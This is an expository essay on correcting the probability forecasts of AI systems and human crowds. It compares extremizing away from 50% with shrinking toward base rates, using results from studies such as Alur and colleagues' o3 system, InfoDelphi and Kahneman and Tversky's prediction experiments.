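Alur and colleagues think that hedging probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. If these people dislike confident mistakes more than vagueness, the model will learn to be cautious. The explanation is plausible but mostly untested. When Metaculus reported that its bots stayed near 50%, a reader suggested comparing them with models that had not been through this training, which ought to be better calibrated. Metaculus had not found any entrant who used such a model.

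Alur and colleagues also tried asking for less hedging in the prompt. This was largely ineffective, and a mathematical correction afterwards was more reliable.

Different training can instead make a model's forecasts too extreme. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained on how events turned out instead of on people's preferences. Without safeguards in its training, the model gave a probability of exactly zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, an unlikely but clearly possible event. It put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. The safeguards made such extreme forecasts less common.

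The scoring rule used to reward a model in training also affects its forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained with five scoring rules, including the Brier and logarithmic scores. The model trained on the Brier score got the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score got the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error. In theory, all five rules should have produced the same forecaster, because each gives the best expected reward for an honest forecast.

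Hedging therefore seems to result from how developers train a particular model, and a slope that suits one model may not suit the next. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models, including Claude Sonnet 4, state overconfident probabilities. Bridgewater's own researchers found in 2026 that a slope of √3 made a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 worse.

### What the correction gained

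Extremizing clearly improved o3's forecasts, however. Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions, starting from the plain average of ten runs, which had a Brier score of 0.1140. The table shows the score after each correction. "Same benchmark" means that they corrected each forecast using a fit to the other 497 questions, and "other dataset" means that they fitted the correction to questions from an earlier study.

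| Correction | Fixed slope of √3 | Fitted to same benchmark | Fitted to other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of the average | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Slope applied to the average log odds | 0.1085 | | |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Isotonic regression fits any curve that never slopes downward, so it can follow the data more closely than Platt scaling, but it is also more likely to fit noise. Every correction beat the uncorrected average. The slope of √3 improved the score by 5.6%, compared with 3.6% from going from one run to ten, and multiplying by a constant takes almost no compute. The correction fitted to the other dataset kept a little over half of the gain.

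Alur and colleagues took the slope of √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden to avoid choosing one that happened to suit their benchmark. That was sensible, but the theorem behind √3 has nothing to do with hedging, so the slope's success on these questions doesn't confirm the theory. The best slope in hindsight was 2.27, which turns a forecast of 60% into about 72%. This suggests that o3's forecasts were too cautious on average, but much less so than in the example where an 85% chance comes out as 60%, which would take a slope of 4.3 to correct.

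The gain came mainly from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%, where extremizing moves probabilities the furthest. The table shows how much a slope of √3 changes the Brier score of a single forecast, and how often the event must happen for the change to improve the score on average. Forecasts below 50% mirror those above it.

| Forecast | After slope √3 | Gain if the event happens | Loss if it doesn't | Break-even frequency |
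|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 0.031 | 0.041 | 57% |
| 60% | 67% | 0.050 | 0.087 | 63% |
| 70% | 81% | 0.055 | 0.170 | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 0.033 | 0.201 | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 0.010 | 0.147 | 94% |
| 99% | 99.97% | 0.0001 | 0.019 | 99.5% |

Extremizing a forecast helps only if the actual frequency is past the halfway point between the old forecast and the new one. Raising 70% forecasts to 81% helps if those events happen 80% of the time. If they happen 72% of the time, 70% was slightly too low, but 81% is further off.

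Extremizing always worsens a forecast on the wrong side of 50%, because it moves the forecast further from the truth. Alur and colleagues stress that corrections help only when the original judgment is on the right side, so good evidence and reasoning matter more. Some models are systematically on the wrong side. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all overestimated the chance of Yes, by between 7 and 14 points on average. When one of them gave about 50%, the event usually happened less than half the time. Suppose a model gives 55% to events that happen 45% of the time. A slope of √3 raises the forecast to 59%, when it should be lowered.

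Alur and colleagues also measured the gains only with the Brier score. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, so the same correction could look worse under it.

### Comparing corrected machines with uncorrected people

In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (September 2024), Phan, Zeng and colleagues announced a forecasting bot built on GPT-4o that they said performed better than experienced human forecasters. On 177 Metaculus questions, its Brier score was 0.0999 before Platt scaling and 0.0934 after. The human crowd scored 0.0952, so the bot beat the crowd only after scaling.

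FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* objected that the crowd's forecasts had not been post-processed like the bot's, and suggested testing whether the bot still wins when they are. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and disclosed its interest in the matter, since a simple bot that could beat people would make much of its work obsolete. But the objection is right. The theory of pooling shows that an average of human forecasts is often too close to 50%, so correcting only the machine's forecasts gives it an advantage unrelated to the information in those forecasts.

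The result had other problems. GPT-4o's training data included events from the end of October 2023, later than Phan and colleagues had assumed, and one test question was about one of these events. When another researcher ran their code on 324 newer questions, the bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141.

Knowledge of the outcome can also make extremizing look better than it is. If a model has seen the answer but still hedges, its forecasts will be on the right side of 50% more often than they would be for real future events, so a large slope will score well. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked information from after the forecast date. Removing the suspicious results worsened the score by 0.17%, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five suspicious results worsened it by 0.55%. Both changes are small compared with the 5.6%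 improvement from the correction. But these checks used uncorrected forecasts, so they don't show whether leaks made the best slope larger.

Alur and colleagues also ran the test that FutureSearch had asked for. The median of the superforecasters' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1110 on the same 498 questions, better than the uncorrected average of o3's ten runs (0.1140) and slightly worse than the corrected system (0.1076). The AI system still scored better when Alur and colleagues corrected the superforecasters' forecasts too, even with the slope that gave the superforecasters their best score. But the difference between the corrected system and the uncorrected superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

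The best slope for the superforecasters was 1.72, so their median forecasts were also too close to 50% on these questions.

### Do ten runs count as ten forecasters?

If n interchangeable forecasters are each calibrated, pooling their forecasts gives a slope of n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between the noise in their evidence. An average of eight superforecasters answered each question, so their slope of 1.72 implies that r was about 0.52. Under the same assumption, the slope of 2.27 for ten runs of o3 implies that r was about 0.38. Ten runs of one model are unlikely to have had more varied evidence than eight people, so pooling probably explains only a small part of the 2.27 and hedging explains most of the rest.

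Even models from different companies make similar mistakes. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved Metaculus questions with their background text, but no search, and asked for probabilities. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Some of the models had probably seen the answers to some questions during training, but the average was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 154 questions where this seemed likely. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

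If r were 0.77, the slope for ten forecasts would be 10/(1 + 9 × 0.77), or about 1.26. Ten forecasts of 70% would become 74%, compared with 81% under a slope of √3.

However, the correlation between errors is only a rough stand-in for r, because r measures the correlation between forecasters' noise once the answer is known, while Spiro's errors also depend on the answer itself. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each get a separate clue that points the right way 70% of the time, so each forecasts 70% or 30%. The clues are independent once we know the answer, so r is 0 and the right slope is 2. If both forecasters say 70%, the pooled forecast should be 84%. But the correlation between their errors is 0.84, because both errors are negative (−0.3 or −0.7) when the event happens and positive when it doesn't. Putting 0.84 into the formula would give a slope of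 1.09 instead of 2.

Spiro's 0.77 therefore overstates r, and 1.26 is probably too low for ten models as different from each other as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The same effect also makes people's errors look more alike, so the comparison with people is fair only if their errors were measured in the same way.

Questions with numerical answers avoid this difficulty. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses about 2.5 million answers to Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The answers came from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the paper measures each error in powers of ten. Across questions, the errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906. By the same formula, ten such runs are worth 1.09 independent forecasters, and thirty are worth 1.10.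 The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.591, so ten models are worth about 1.6 independent forecasters.

Their explanation is that each model has a typical error on each question, which all of its runs share. The runs' deviations from that error are nearly uncorrelated. Averaging more runs therefore gives a better estimate of the model's typical answer, but that answer isn't much closer to the truth than a single run's. Teams of thirty runs typically had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single run's. Without the shared error, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Letting the runs debate each other removed 93% of their disagreement but left the shared error almost unchanged.

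When a forecasting system searches the web, each run can choose its own searches, so two runs of the same model may find different evidence, as in Murphy's example of five runs that diverged. The models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments had nothing to look up and were much weaker than o3, so the 0.906 is probably too high for a good forecasting system.

Disagreement between runs gives another way to estimate how much to extremize. If the individual forecasts are calibrated, their average's distance from its long-run mean needs to be multiplied by the mean variance of the individual forecasts divided by the variance of the average. The gain in Brier score from averaging equals the variance between runs. In Alur and colleagues' tests, going from one run to ten improved the score by 0.0042, so runs on the same question typically differed from their average by about 6.5 percentage points.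 Suppose the averages have a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, or a variance of 0.09. The factor is then (0.09 + 0.0042)/0.09, or about 1.05. For Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 system, where averaging ten runs improved the score by about 0.010, it would be about 1.11.

These factors are only rough guides because they apply to percentage points instead of log odds, the 30 points are an assumption, and each run is assumed to be calibrated. But if runs mostly agree, there is little private evidence that averaging could leave out. Pooling ten runs of one model might justify a slope of 1.05 to 1.25. To reach a slope of 2.27, hedging or some peculiarity of the 498 questions would then have to account for a further factor of about 1.8 to 2.2.

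Forecasts from different models give a pool more information than forecasts from a single model. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The best team used two forecasts from a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on forecasting questions, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third best by itself, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. With only 113 questions and no confidence intervals,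 the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Aitchison and colleagues' system limited every combined forecast to between 5% and 95%, partly to avoid a disastrous logarithmic score when a very confident forecast is wrong. This is closer to the opposite of extremizing, and they did not test whether extremizing the combined forecast would help.

The best argument for extremizing a pooled forecast may come from combining an AI system with a human market. On 1,610 harder questions from prediction markets, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market price had 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI system, scored 0.106. The AI system therefore added information that the price didn't already include, even though it was less accurate. If the market and the AI system both say 70%, for partly different reasons, the right forecast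 could be higher than 70%. Alur and colleagues required the two weights to add up to 1, so their combined forecast always lay between the system's forecast and the market price.

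## The case for shrinking forecasts toward base rates

The case for shrinking starts from evidence that many forecasters are not calibrated, although the theory of pooling assumes they are. They move further from the base rate than the reliability of their evidence justifies, and shrinking corrects this by moving their forecasts part of the way back. Psychologists made this argument about people long before anyone made it about language models.

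### Predictions that ignore the base rate

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave 114 psychology graduate students a short sketch of a student, Tom W. The sketch described him as intelligent but not very creative, fond of order and neat systems, and a writer of dull prose with the occasional corny pun, with little sympathy for other people. The students ranked nine fields of graduate study by how likely Tom was to be in each, and more than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education.

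A separate group had guessed that 20% of American graduate students were in humanities and education and 7% in computer science. By those guesses, before anyone read the sketch, Tom was about three times as likely to be in humanities and education as in computer science. The sketch could justify choosing computer science if it was accurate and people like Tom were more than three times as common among computer science students as among humanities and education students. But the students had little faith in it. It came from personality tests Tom took in his last year of high school, and the students' median estimate was that predictions from such tests pick the right field 23% of the time. By the other group's guesses, someone who always answered "humanities and education" would be right 20% of the time.

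The students' ranking was almost the same (correlation 0.97) as that of a third group, which had judged only how much Tom resembled the typical student in each field. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge how likely something is by how well it fits the description and ignore how common it is.

They argue that the more accurate a forecaster expects to be, the more weight the details of the case deserve, and that a forecaster who expects to be inaccurate should stay close to the base rate. To test whether people follow this rule, they told one group that predictions from similar sketches were right about 55% of the time and another group that they were right about 27% of the time. The second group was less confident in its first choices (56% on average, against 70%), but its rankings were no closer to the base rates.

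In another experiment, one group read that a set of descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group read that the same descriptions came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, this change should multiply the odds that a man is an engineer by (70/30)/(30/70), or 5.44, whatever his description. If a description warrants a 50% probability in the first group, it therefore warrants 84% in the second. The groups' average estimates were 50% and 55%.

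Without a description, people correctly answered 30% and 70%. But when they read about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability, both groups ignored the base rate and gave a median answer of 50%, even though the description contained no hint of either profession.

### Predictions that don't regress

Numerical predictions should also stay closer to the average when the evidence is weaker. If a test score has a correlation of r with the outcome, and we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, the best straight-line prediction is

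predicted outcome = r × test score

If a test has a correlation of 0.3 with an outcome, someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the test should get a predicted outcome only 0.6 standard deviations above average. This is regression to the mean, and the correlation has the same role as a slope below 1 in the correction formula.

Kahneman and Tversky found that people barely shrink their predictions toward the average when the evidence is weak. They asked students to predict the grades of ten hypothetical students from percentile scores. One group saw how each student's actual grades ranked, so it only had to convert one scale into another. Another group saw scores on a test of "mental concentration", which could change a lot with sleep and mood. The second group's predictions should have varied much less, but their standard deviation was 0.87 grade points, compared with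 0.91 for the first group.

Experienced judges also made predictions that were too spread out. Officers who assessed candidates for the Israeli army over several days predicted each successful candidate's final grade in officer training. They knew from research that their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the grades, so the predictions should have been much less spread out than the grades. Instead, the two distributions were almost identical, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

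### Experts' "sure things"

These experiments used small, artificial tasks. The best-known evidence from real forecasts comes from Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which analyzed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not happen. If "sure thing" meant 95% and "little or no chance" meant 5%, matching the forecasts to these frequencies would have required a slope of about 0.34 for the sure things and 0.59 for the near-impossible events.

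The review adds that the experts did little better than a dart-throwing chimp. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, object that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and that the data never showed the experts were no better than chance. The experts still had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates when forecasting changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators. A forecaster who can't beat the base rate should usually stay close to it.

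The 2016 US presidential election is a more recent example. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning and the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. When she lost, a 98% forecast got a Brier score of 0.96, against 0.49 for a 70% forecast. A slope of about 0.22 would bring 98% down to 70%. One election can't show that 98% was wrong, but Tetlock's earlier data give a reason to distrust forecasts that high.

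Not all experts are overconfident. Researchers who assessed 1,514 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports found that the analysts were mainly underconfident, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. A large record of human forecasts can therefore justify either shrinking or extremizing, depending on who made the forecasts.

### Why noise calls for shrinking

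There is also a statistical reason to shrink, which doesn't depend on any quirk of human psychology. Suppose a forecaster's stated log odds, x, are the sum of s, the log odds that the evidence supports, and e, an error:

x = s + e

Across many questions, s varies around the anchor, and e averages zero and is unrelated to s. Take the anchor to be 50%, so that s also averages zero. If we multiply the stated log odds by a slope a, the expected squared error of the result is

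(1 − a)² × signal variance + a² × error variance

Here the signal variance is the variance of s and the error variance is the variance of e. A small slope throws away good information, which makes the part with the signal variance large. A slope near 1 keeps all of the forecaster's error. The total is smallest when

a = signal variance / (signal variance + error variance)

The slope for shrinking a forecast toward the base rate is below 1 if the forecaster makes any error. If the forecaster's errors have the same variance as the true probabilities, the slope is 0.5, so with a base rate of 60%, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%. A very high forecast is more likely than a moderate one to contain an upward error, so it should come down more.

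75% is slightly too high, because we are still unsure of the right log odds, and averaging over that uncertainty moves the probability a little closer to 50%. If s and e both have a standard deviation of 1.5, the right forecast is about 71%.

Averaging reduces the error and therefore the need to shrink. If ten runs have independent errors, the error variance of their average log odds is a tenth as large. With equal variances for a single run, the slope is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and an average of 90% becomes 88%. But averaging does nothing about an error that all the runs share. The table shows what an average forecast of 90% should become, depending on how much of a single run's error variance is shared:

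| Runs averaged | None shared | Half shared | 90% shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 88% | 80% | 76% | 75% |
| 100 | 90% | 81% | 76% | 75% |

When runs share half of their error, averaging a hundred of them instead of ten barely reduces the forecast's error. The average becomes more stable but is still too extreme.

This is consistent with the pooling theory, in which forecasters with noisy evidence need extremizing, because those forecasters have already allowed for the noise. In Neyman's model, each forecaster receives a noisy signal, knows how noisy it is, and states a suitably cautious probability. The error e, by contrast, is noise that the forecaster hasn't allowed for, like the effect of sleep on the test scores that students treated as reliable. A calibrated forecaster needs no shrinking, however poor their evidence, because their probabilities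 are already cautious enough.

Human forecasters have a lot of this kind of noise. In 2021, Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers used data from the Good Judgment Project to separate three influences on forecasting accuracy. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the variation in forecasts that is correlated with outcomes, and noise is the variation that isn't. They found that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy partly by reducing noise.

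For AI forecasters, noise between runs justifies only a little shrinking. With the earlier estimates for o3 (a spread of 6.5 points between runs and 30 points between questions), the formula gives a slope of about 0.95 for one run and over 0.99 for the average of ten. Murphy's correction shrinks a forecast more when its runs disagree more, so it can respond only to this part of the error. A strong case for shrinking AI forecasts therefore requires evidence of errors that all the runs share, which we can detect only by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

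### InfoDelphi

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence of this kind in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. They built InfoDelphi, a forecasting system at Carnegie Mellon University that uses three agents, all copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini. A search engine first collects up to 20 documents on each question. All three agents read the most relevant half and split the rest among them, so each agent has some documents that the others haven't seen.

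Each agent makes a forecast and writes an argument that cites its documents. The agents then read each other's arguments and the cited documents, but not each other's probabilities, and forecast again. The system averages the three final forecasts and shrinks the result toward 30%. It keeps half of the distance for averages above 30%, and 0.8 of the distance for averages below it:

- above 30%: corrected forecast = 30% + 0.5 × (average − 30%)
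- below 30%: corrected forecast = 30% + 0.8 × (average − 30%)

The rule turns 80% into 55%, 50% into 40%, and 10% into 14%. Alur and colleagues' slope of √3 would instead raise 80% to 92%. Unlike Platt scaling, the rule works on the probabilities directly, so its output always stays between 6% and 65%. That would be a serious defect on questions whose answer is nearly certain, because an event that always happens would get at most 65%, for a Brier score of at least 0.12.

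Li and colleagues tested the system on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, of which 23.2% resolved Yes, and on 231 questions from a benchmark called FutureX, of which 35.5% resolved Yes. They also ran nine other methods on the same documents with the same model and gave each one the same correction. This is the kind of even-handed comparison that FutureSearch had asked for. Shrinking improved every method on both sets. The table shows Brier scores before and after shrinking for some of them:

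| Method | Polymarket, before | Polymarket, after | FutureX, before | FutureX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 0.2063 | 0.1738 | 0.2611 | 0.2158 |
| One agent, average of five answers | 0.1965 | 0.1706 | 0.2713 | 0.2218 |
| Three agents debating the same documents | 0.1815 | 0.1650 | 0.2433 | 0.2064 |
| Imitation of Alur and colleagues' system | 0.1897 | 0.1651 | 0.2764 | 0.2223 |
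| InfoDelphi | 0.1647 | 0.1575 | 0.2212 | 0.2006 |
| Always stating the set's base rate | 0.1782 | | 0.2290 | |

Before shrinking, none of the nine other methods beat forecasting the base rate for every question. The models could distinguish likely events from unlikely ones to some extent, but they exaggerated the differences so much that they lost more accuracy than they gained. After shrinking, eight of the nine beat the base rate on the Polymarket questions and six did on FutureX.

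The imitation of Alur and colleagues' system also used ten agents and a supervisor but left out the extremizing step. Shrinking its forecasts improved its score by 13% on one set and 20% on the other. The original used o3, which could run its own searches, while the imitation used a smaller model limited to a fixed set of documents. The same design can therefore need opposite corrections, depending on the model and the evidence it has.

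Li and colleagues chose the three numbers in the rule (30%, 0.5 and 0.8) after seeing how their system's forecasts compared with outcomes on the Polymarket questions, so the gains on those questions are somewhat overstated. The gains were larger when they applied the rule unchanged to FutureX, which means tuning alone doesn't explain its success. Changing the anchor to 20% or 40%, or making the pull on either side stronger or weaker, still gave better scores than no correction on both sets of questions.

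They also fitted ordinary Platt scaling to InfoDelphi's forecasts. The slope was 0.56 on the Polymarket questions and 0.38 on FutureX, both far below 1. Together with each fit's constant, these slopes imply an anchor of 24% for Polymarket and 34% for FutureX. These anchors are very close to the base rates of 23.2% and 35.5%, although the method doesn't require them to be.

Under the noise formula, a slope of 0.56 means that the error variance of the averaged forecast is about 78% of the signal variance. If the three agents' errors were unrelated, averaging would remove much of that error, so much of it must be shared. Li and colleagues observed that when all the agents had the same documents, one round of debate removed about three quarters of their disagreement, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. Giving the agents different documents reduced the problem but left enough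 shared error for shrinking to help.

Shrinking InfoDelphi's forecasts helped even though the prompt already told its agents to start from a base rate, move toward it when their evidence was indirect or out of date, and check whether each number looked like "a hedge or a headline". As with o3's hedging, correcting the forecasts afterward did more than the prompt.

Every method used the same short documents and the same small model, so these results may not carry over to the best systems of late 2026, which do their own searches and use much stronger models. A forecaster with less information should stay closer to the base rate, and the agents didn't adjust for how little information they had.

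### Too many forecasts of Yes

InfoDelphi's correction is stronger above 30% because the agents' overconfidence was mostly toward Yes. They gave Yes too high a probability on questions that usually resolve No, but their low forecasts were close to calibrated.

This tendency to overpredict Yes goes back at least to early 2024, when Schoenegger and colleagues asked twelve language models 31 questions from a forecasting tournament. The questions resolved Yes and No about equally often, but the models' average forecast was significantly above 50%. Lu (2025) points out in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that about 30 questions give little statistical power. But Spiro later found the same tendency in three models on a much larger set, and Li and colleagues found it again in 2026 with a newer model.

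In one of their examples, three agents forecast whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say the word "nervous" when she appeared on *Saturday Night Live* on October 18, 2025. Two gave probabilities of 68% and 72%, based on a recent interview in which she used the word and news reports confirming her appearance. The third gave 22%, because any particular word is unlikely to come up in one short appearance. After the agents read each other's arguments, the first two lowered their forecasts to 28% and 24%. The final forecast was 26%, and Carpenter didn't say the word.

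The first two agents made the same mistake as the students who read about Tom W.: they found evidence that fitted the event and did not consider how often such events happen. This mistake is easy to make because forecasting questions usually ask whether a specific event will happen by a date, and a search for that event mostly returns articles about it. Li and colleagues warned the agents in their prompt that such questions resolve No "more often than the surrounding discussion suggests".

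When three agents shared all the documents and debated the question, the interview misled all of them and they settled on 68%. InfoDelphi's shrinking rule would have changed that forecast to 49%, lowering the Brier score from 0.46 to 0.24. This is a large improvement, but a better reading of the evidence improved the score much more.

Overconfidence and overpredicting Yes both make high forecasts too high, but they have opposite effects on low forecasts. An overconfident model's low forecasts are too low and should go up, while a model that overpredicts Yes on every question has low forecasts that are too high and should come down. Shrinking only forecasts of 30% or higher improved the score slightly on the Polymarket questions (0.1558 instead of 0.1575) and worsened it slightly on FutureX (0.2030 instead of 0.2006). Because this evidence is mixed, the case for pulling high forecasts down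 is much stronger than the case for pulling low ones up.

### Overconfidence in other tests

Lu tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, giving each model news summaries and averaging five answers. Most of the models were overconfident, especially about events they thought likely. Qwen3-32B was almost certain of events that happened about half the time. GPT-4.1 was well calibrated up to about 70%, but its forecasts above that were far too high. The models were fairly well calibrated below 10%. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with another model and other questions.

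Language models are also overconfident when they forecast stock returns. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's return, with a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. On 500 randomly chosen cases, the range contained the outcome about 69% of the time. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past returns would have contained it 78% of the time.

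The same numbers can be read as yes-or-no forecasts. GPT-4o in effect gave a 10% chance that the return would exceed its high value, which happened 19% of the time, and a 10% chance that the return would fall below its low value, which happened 11% of the time. Shrinking toward 50% with a slope of 0.66 would correct the high-end forecasts, but the low-end forecasts needed almost no correction.

GPT-4o's expected returns were also too optimistic, averaging 2.0% a month when actual returns averaged 1.1%. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked it to rank ten stocks by their next week's return, based on the previous twelve weeks. GPT-4o ranked recent winners highly, although stocks that have just risen tend to fall back a little. In simulated data, it relied relatively more on recent returns when they were less informative about future ones, the opposite of what regression requires. The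 best prompt they found reduced the problem by only about 30%.

People do worse on this sort of task. Moore, a researcher on the Good Judgment Project, describes a study in which chief financial officers gave 80% ranges for the return on the S&P 500, and fewer than a third of the ranges contained the outcome. If returns are roughly normally distributed, GPT-4o's ranges need to be only about a quarter wider, while the officers' need to be much wider.

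### Hedging and overconfidence in the same forecaster

Alur and colleagues, however, found clear signs of hedging. Both findings can be right, because a forecaster can be too cautious in one part of the probability scale and too confident in another.

Kahneman and Tversky noted that people tend to avoid the extremes of any scale, even when they are only converting a number from one scale to another. The people in their experiments both ignored the reliability of the evidence and avoided extreme answers.

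A language model's calibration can also change with the prompt. When Lu asked the models to write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the answer, two versions of Claude Sonnet became underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. With a direct question, o3 was closer to calibrated. Alur and colleagues found that its forecasts needed a slope of 2.27, but their version of o3 ran its own searches and answered different questions.

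Whether a single correction can fix a model's errors depends on where on the probability scale they occur. Consider a model whose 10% forecasts come true 3% of the time and whose 80% forecasts come true 60% of the time. It is underconfident at the low end and overconfident at the high end, but in both cases it overpredicts Yes. Platt scaling fixes both errors with a slope of about 1.1 and a constant of about −1.1, which lowers every forecast with very little shrinking or extremizing.

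No single slope can fix a model that is underconfident in the middle of the scale and overconfident at both ends. Suppose events given 60% happen 67% of the time, and events given 95% happen 85% of the time. Correcting the 60% forecasts takes a slope of 1.73, while correcting the 95% forecasts takes 0.59. If we apply 1.73 to everything, the average Brier score improves as long as 60% forecasts are more than about twice as common as 95% forecasts. The average logarithmic score improves only if they are about 27 times as common, because the correction turns 95% into 99.4% and 15% of those events don't happen.

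Alur and colleagues' gains in Brier score came mostly from the middle of the scale, so forecasts at the very top could still be overconfident. To find out, a developer would have to plot how often events happen for each range of forecasts and check whether forecasts above 90% need the same correction as those near 60%.

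## Choosing the anchor: 50% or the base rate

People who extremize AI forecasts and people who shrink them usually start from different anchors. Alur and colleagues push forecasts away from 50%, while InfoDelphi pulls them toward 30%, roughly the share of its questions that resolve Yes. Some of the dispute comes from this difference alone.

On a question with a base rate of 10%, one developer multiplies the forecast's log odds by √3, which pushes it away from 50%. Another moves the forecast halfway to the base rate in log odds. The last column of the table shows a third option, extremizing away from the base rate.

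| Stated forecast | Slope √3 away from 50% | Halfway to the 10% base rate | Slope √3 away from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.24% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 19% | 18% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 83% |
| 70% | 81% | 34% | 96% |

If the forecast is 30%, the extremizer ends up at 19% and the shrinker at 18%, so they have nothing to argue about. If it is 70%, they end up at 81% and 34%. If it is 3%, the shrinker's number is 23 times the extremizer's. The two corrections move a forecast in the same direction only when it lies between the base rate and 50%. Above 50%, extremizing raises the forecast and shrinking lowers it, and below the base rate it is the other way around. (If the base rate is above 50%, they agree on forecasts between 50% and the base rate, which both corrections raise.)

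The last column shows that whether extremizing raises or lowers a forecast can depend on the anchor. A forecast of 30% falls to 19% when the anchor is 50% and rises to 54% when the anchor is the base rate.

Some real forecasts fall in the range where the two sides agree. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) compares language models' forecasts of whether phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. About 75% of the trials were completed, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 66% for Claude to 71% for GPT-5.5. Extremizing a 66% forecast away from 50% with a slope of √3 raises it to 76%, and moving it halfway to the base rate raises it to 71%. Individual forecasts can still fall outside the range. DeepSeek's model gave exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its forecasts scored worse than always forecasting the base rate until Platt scaling made them less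 extreme.

### Each error has its own anchor

The right anchor depends on what went wrong with the forecast. A model that hedges moves its forecasts toward 50%, whatever the base rate is, so correcting them means moving them away from 50%. An average of calibrated forecasts gives too much weight to the starting point the forecasters share, so it should move away from that point. A noisy forecast should move toward the base rate, because the true probabilities cluster around it.

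A forecaster can have more than one of these problems, and corrections with different anchors don't cancel out. Suppose a model hedges, which calls for a slope of 1.5 away from 50%, and is also noisy, which calls for a slope of 0.7 toward a base rate of 10%. The slopes multiply to 1.05, which changes the forecast little, but the pull toward the base rate also subtracts 0.66 in log odds. Together, the corrections turn a forecast of 70% into 56% and one of 30% into 18%.

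### When a crowd starts from the wrong place

Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, argue that extremizing from 50% can make an average worse if the forecasters share a biased prior, meaning a common starting point other than 50%. One example they use is the false statement "Jacksonville is the capital city of Florida". Jacksonville is the state's largest city, so many people may start out thinking the statement is probably true.

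Suppose that everyone starts at 70%, and that each person's own knowledge then moves them, on average, a fifth of the way to the truth. The average forecast will be about 76% if the statement is true and about 56% if it is false. An average of 56% is strong evidence that the statement is false, because people's own knowledge pulled them down from 70%. Extremizing that 56% away from 50% with a slope of 3, which is within the range Peker and Wilkening tested, raises it to 67%, while the same slope away from 70% lowers it to 27%.

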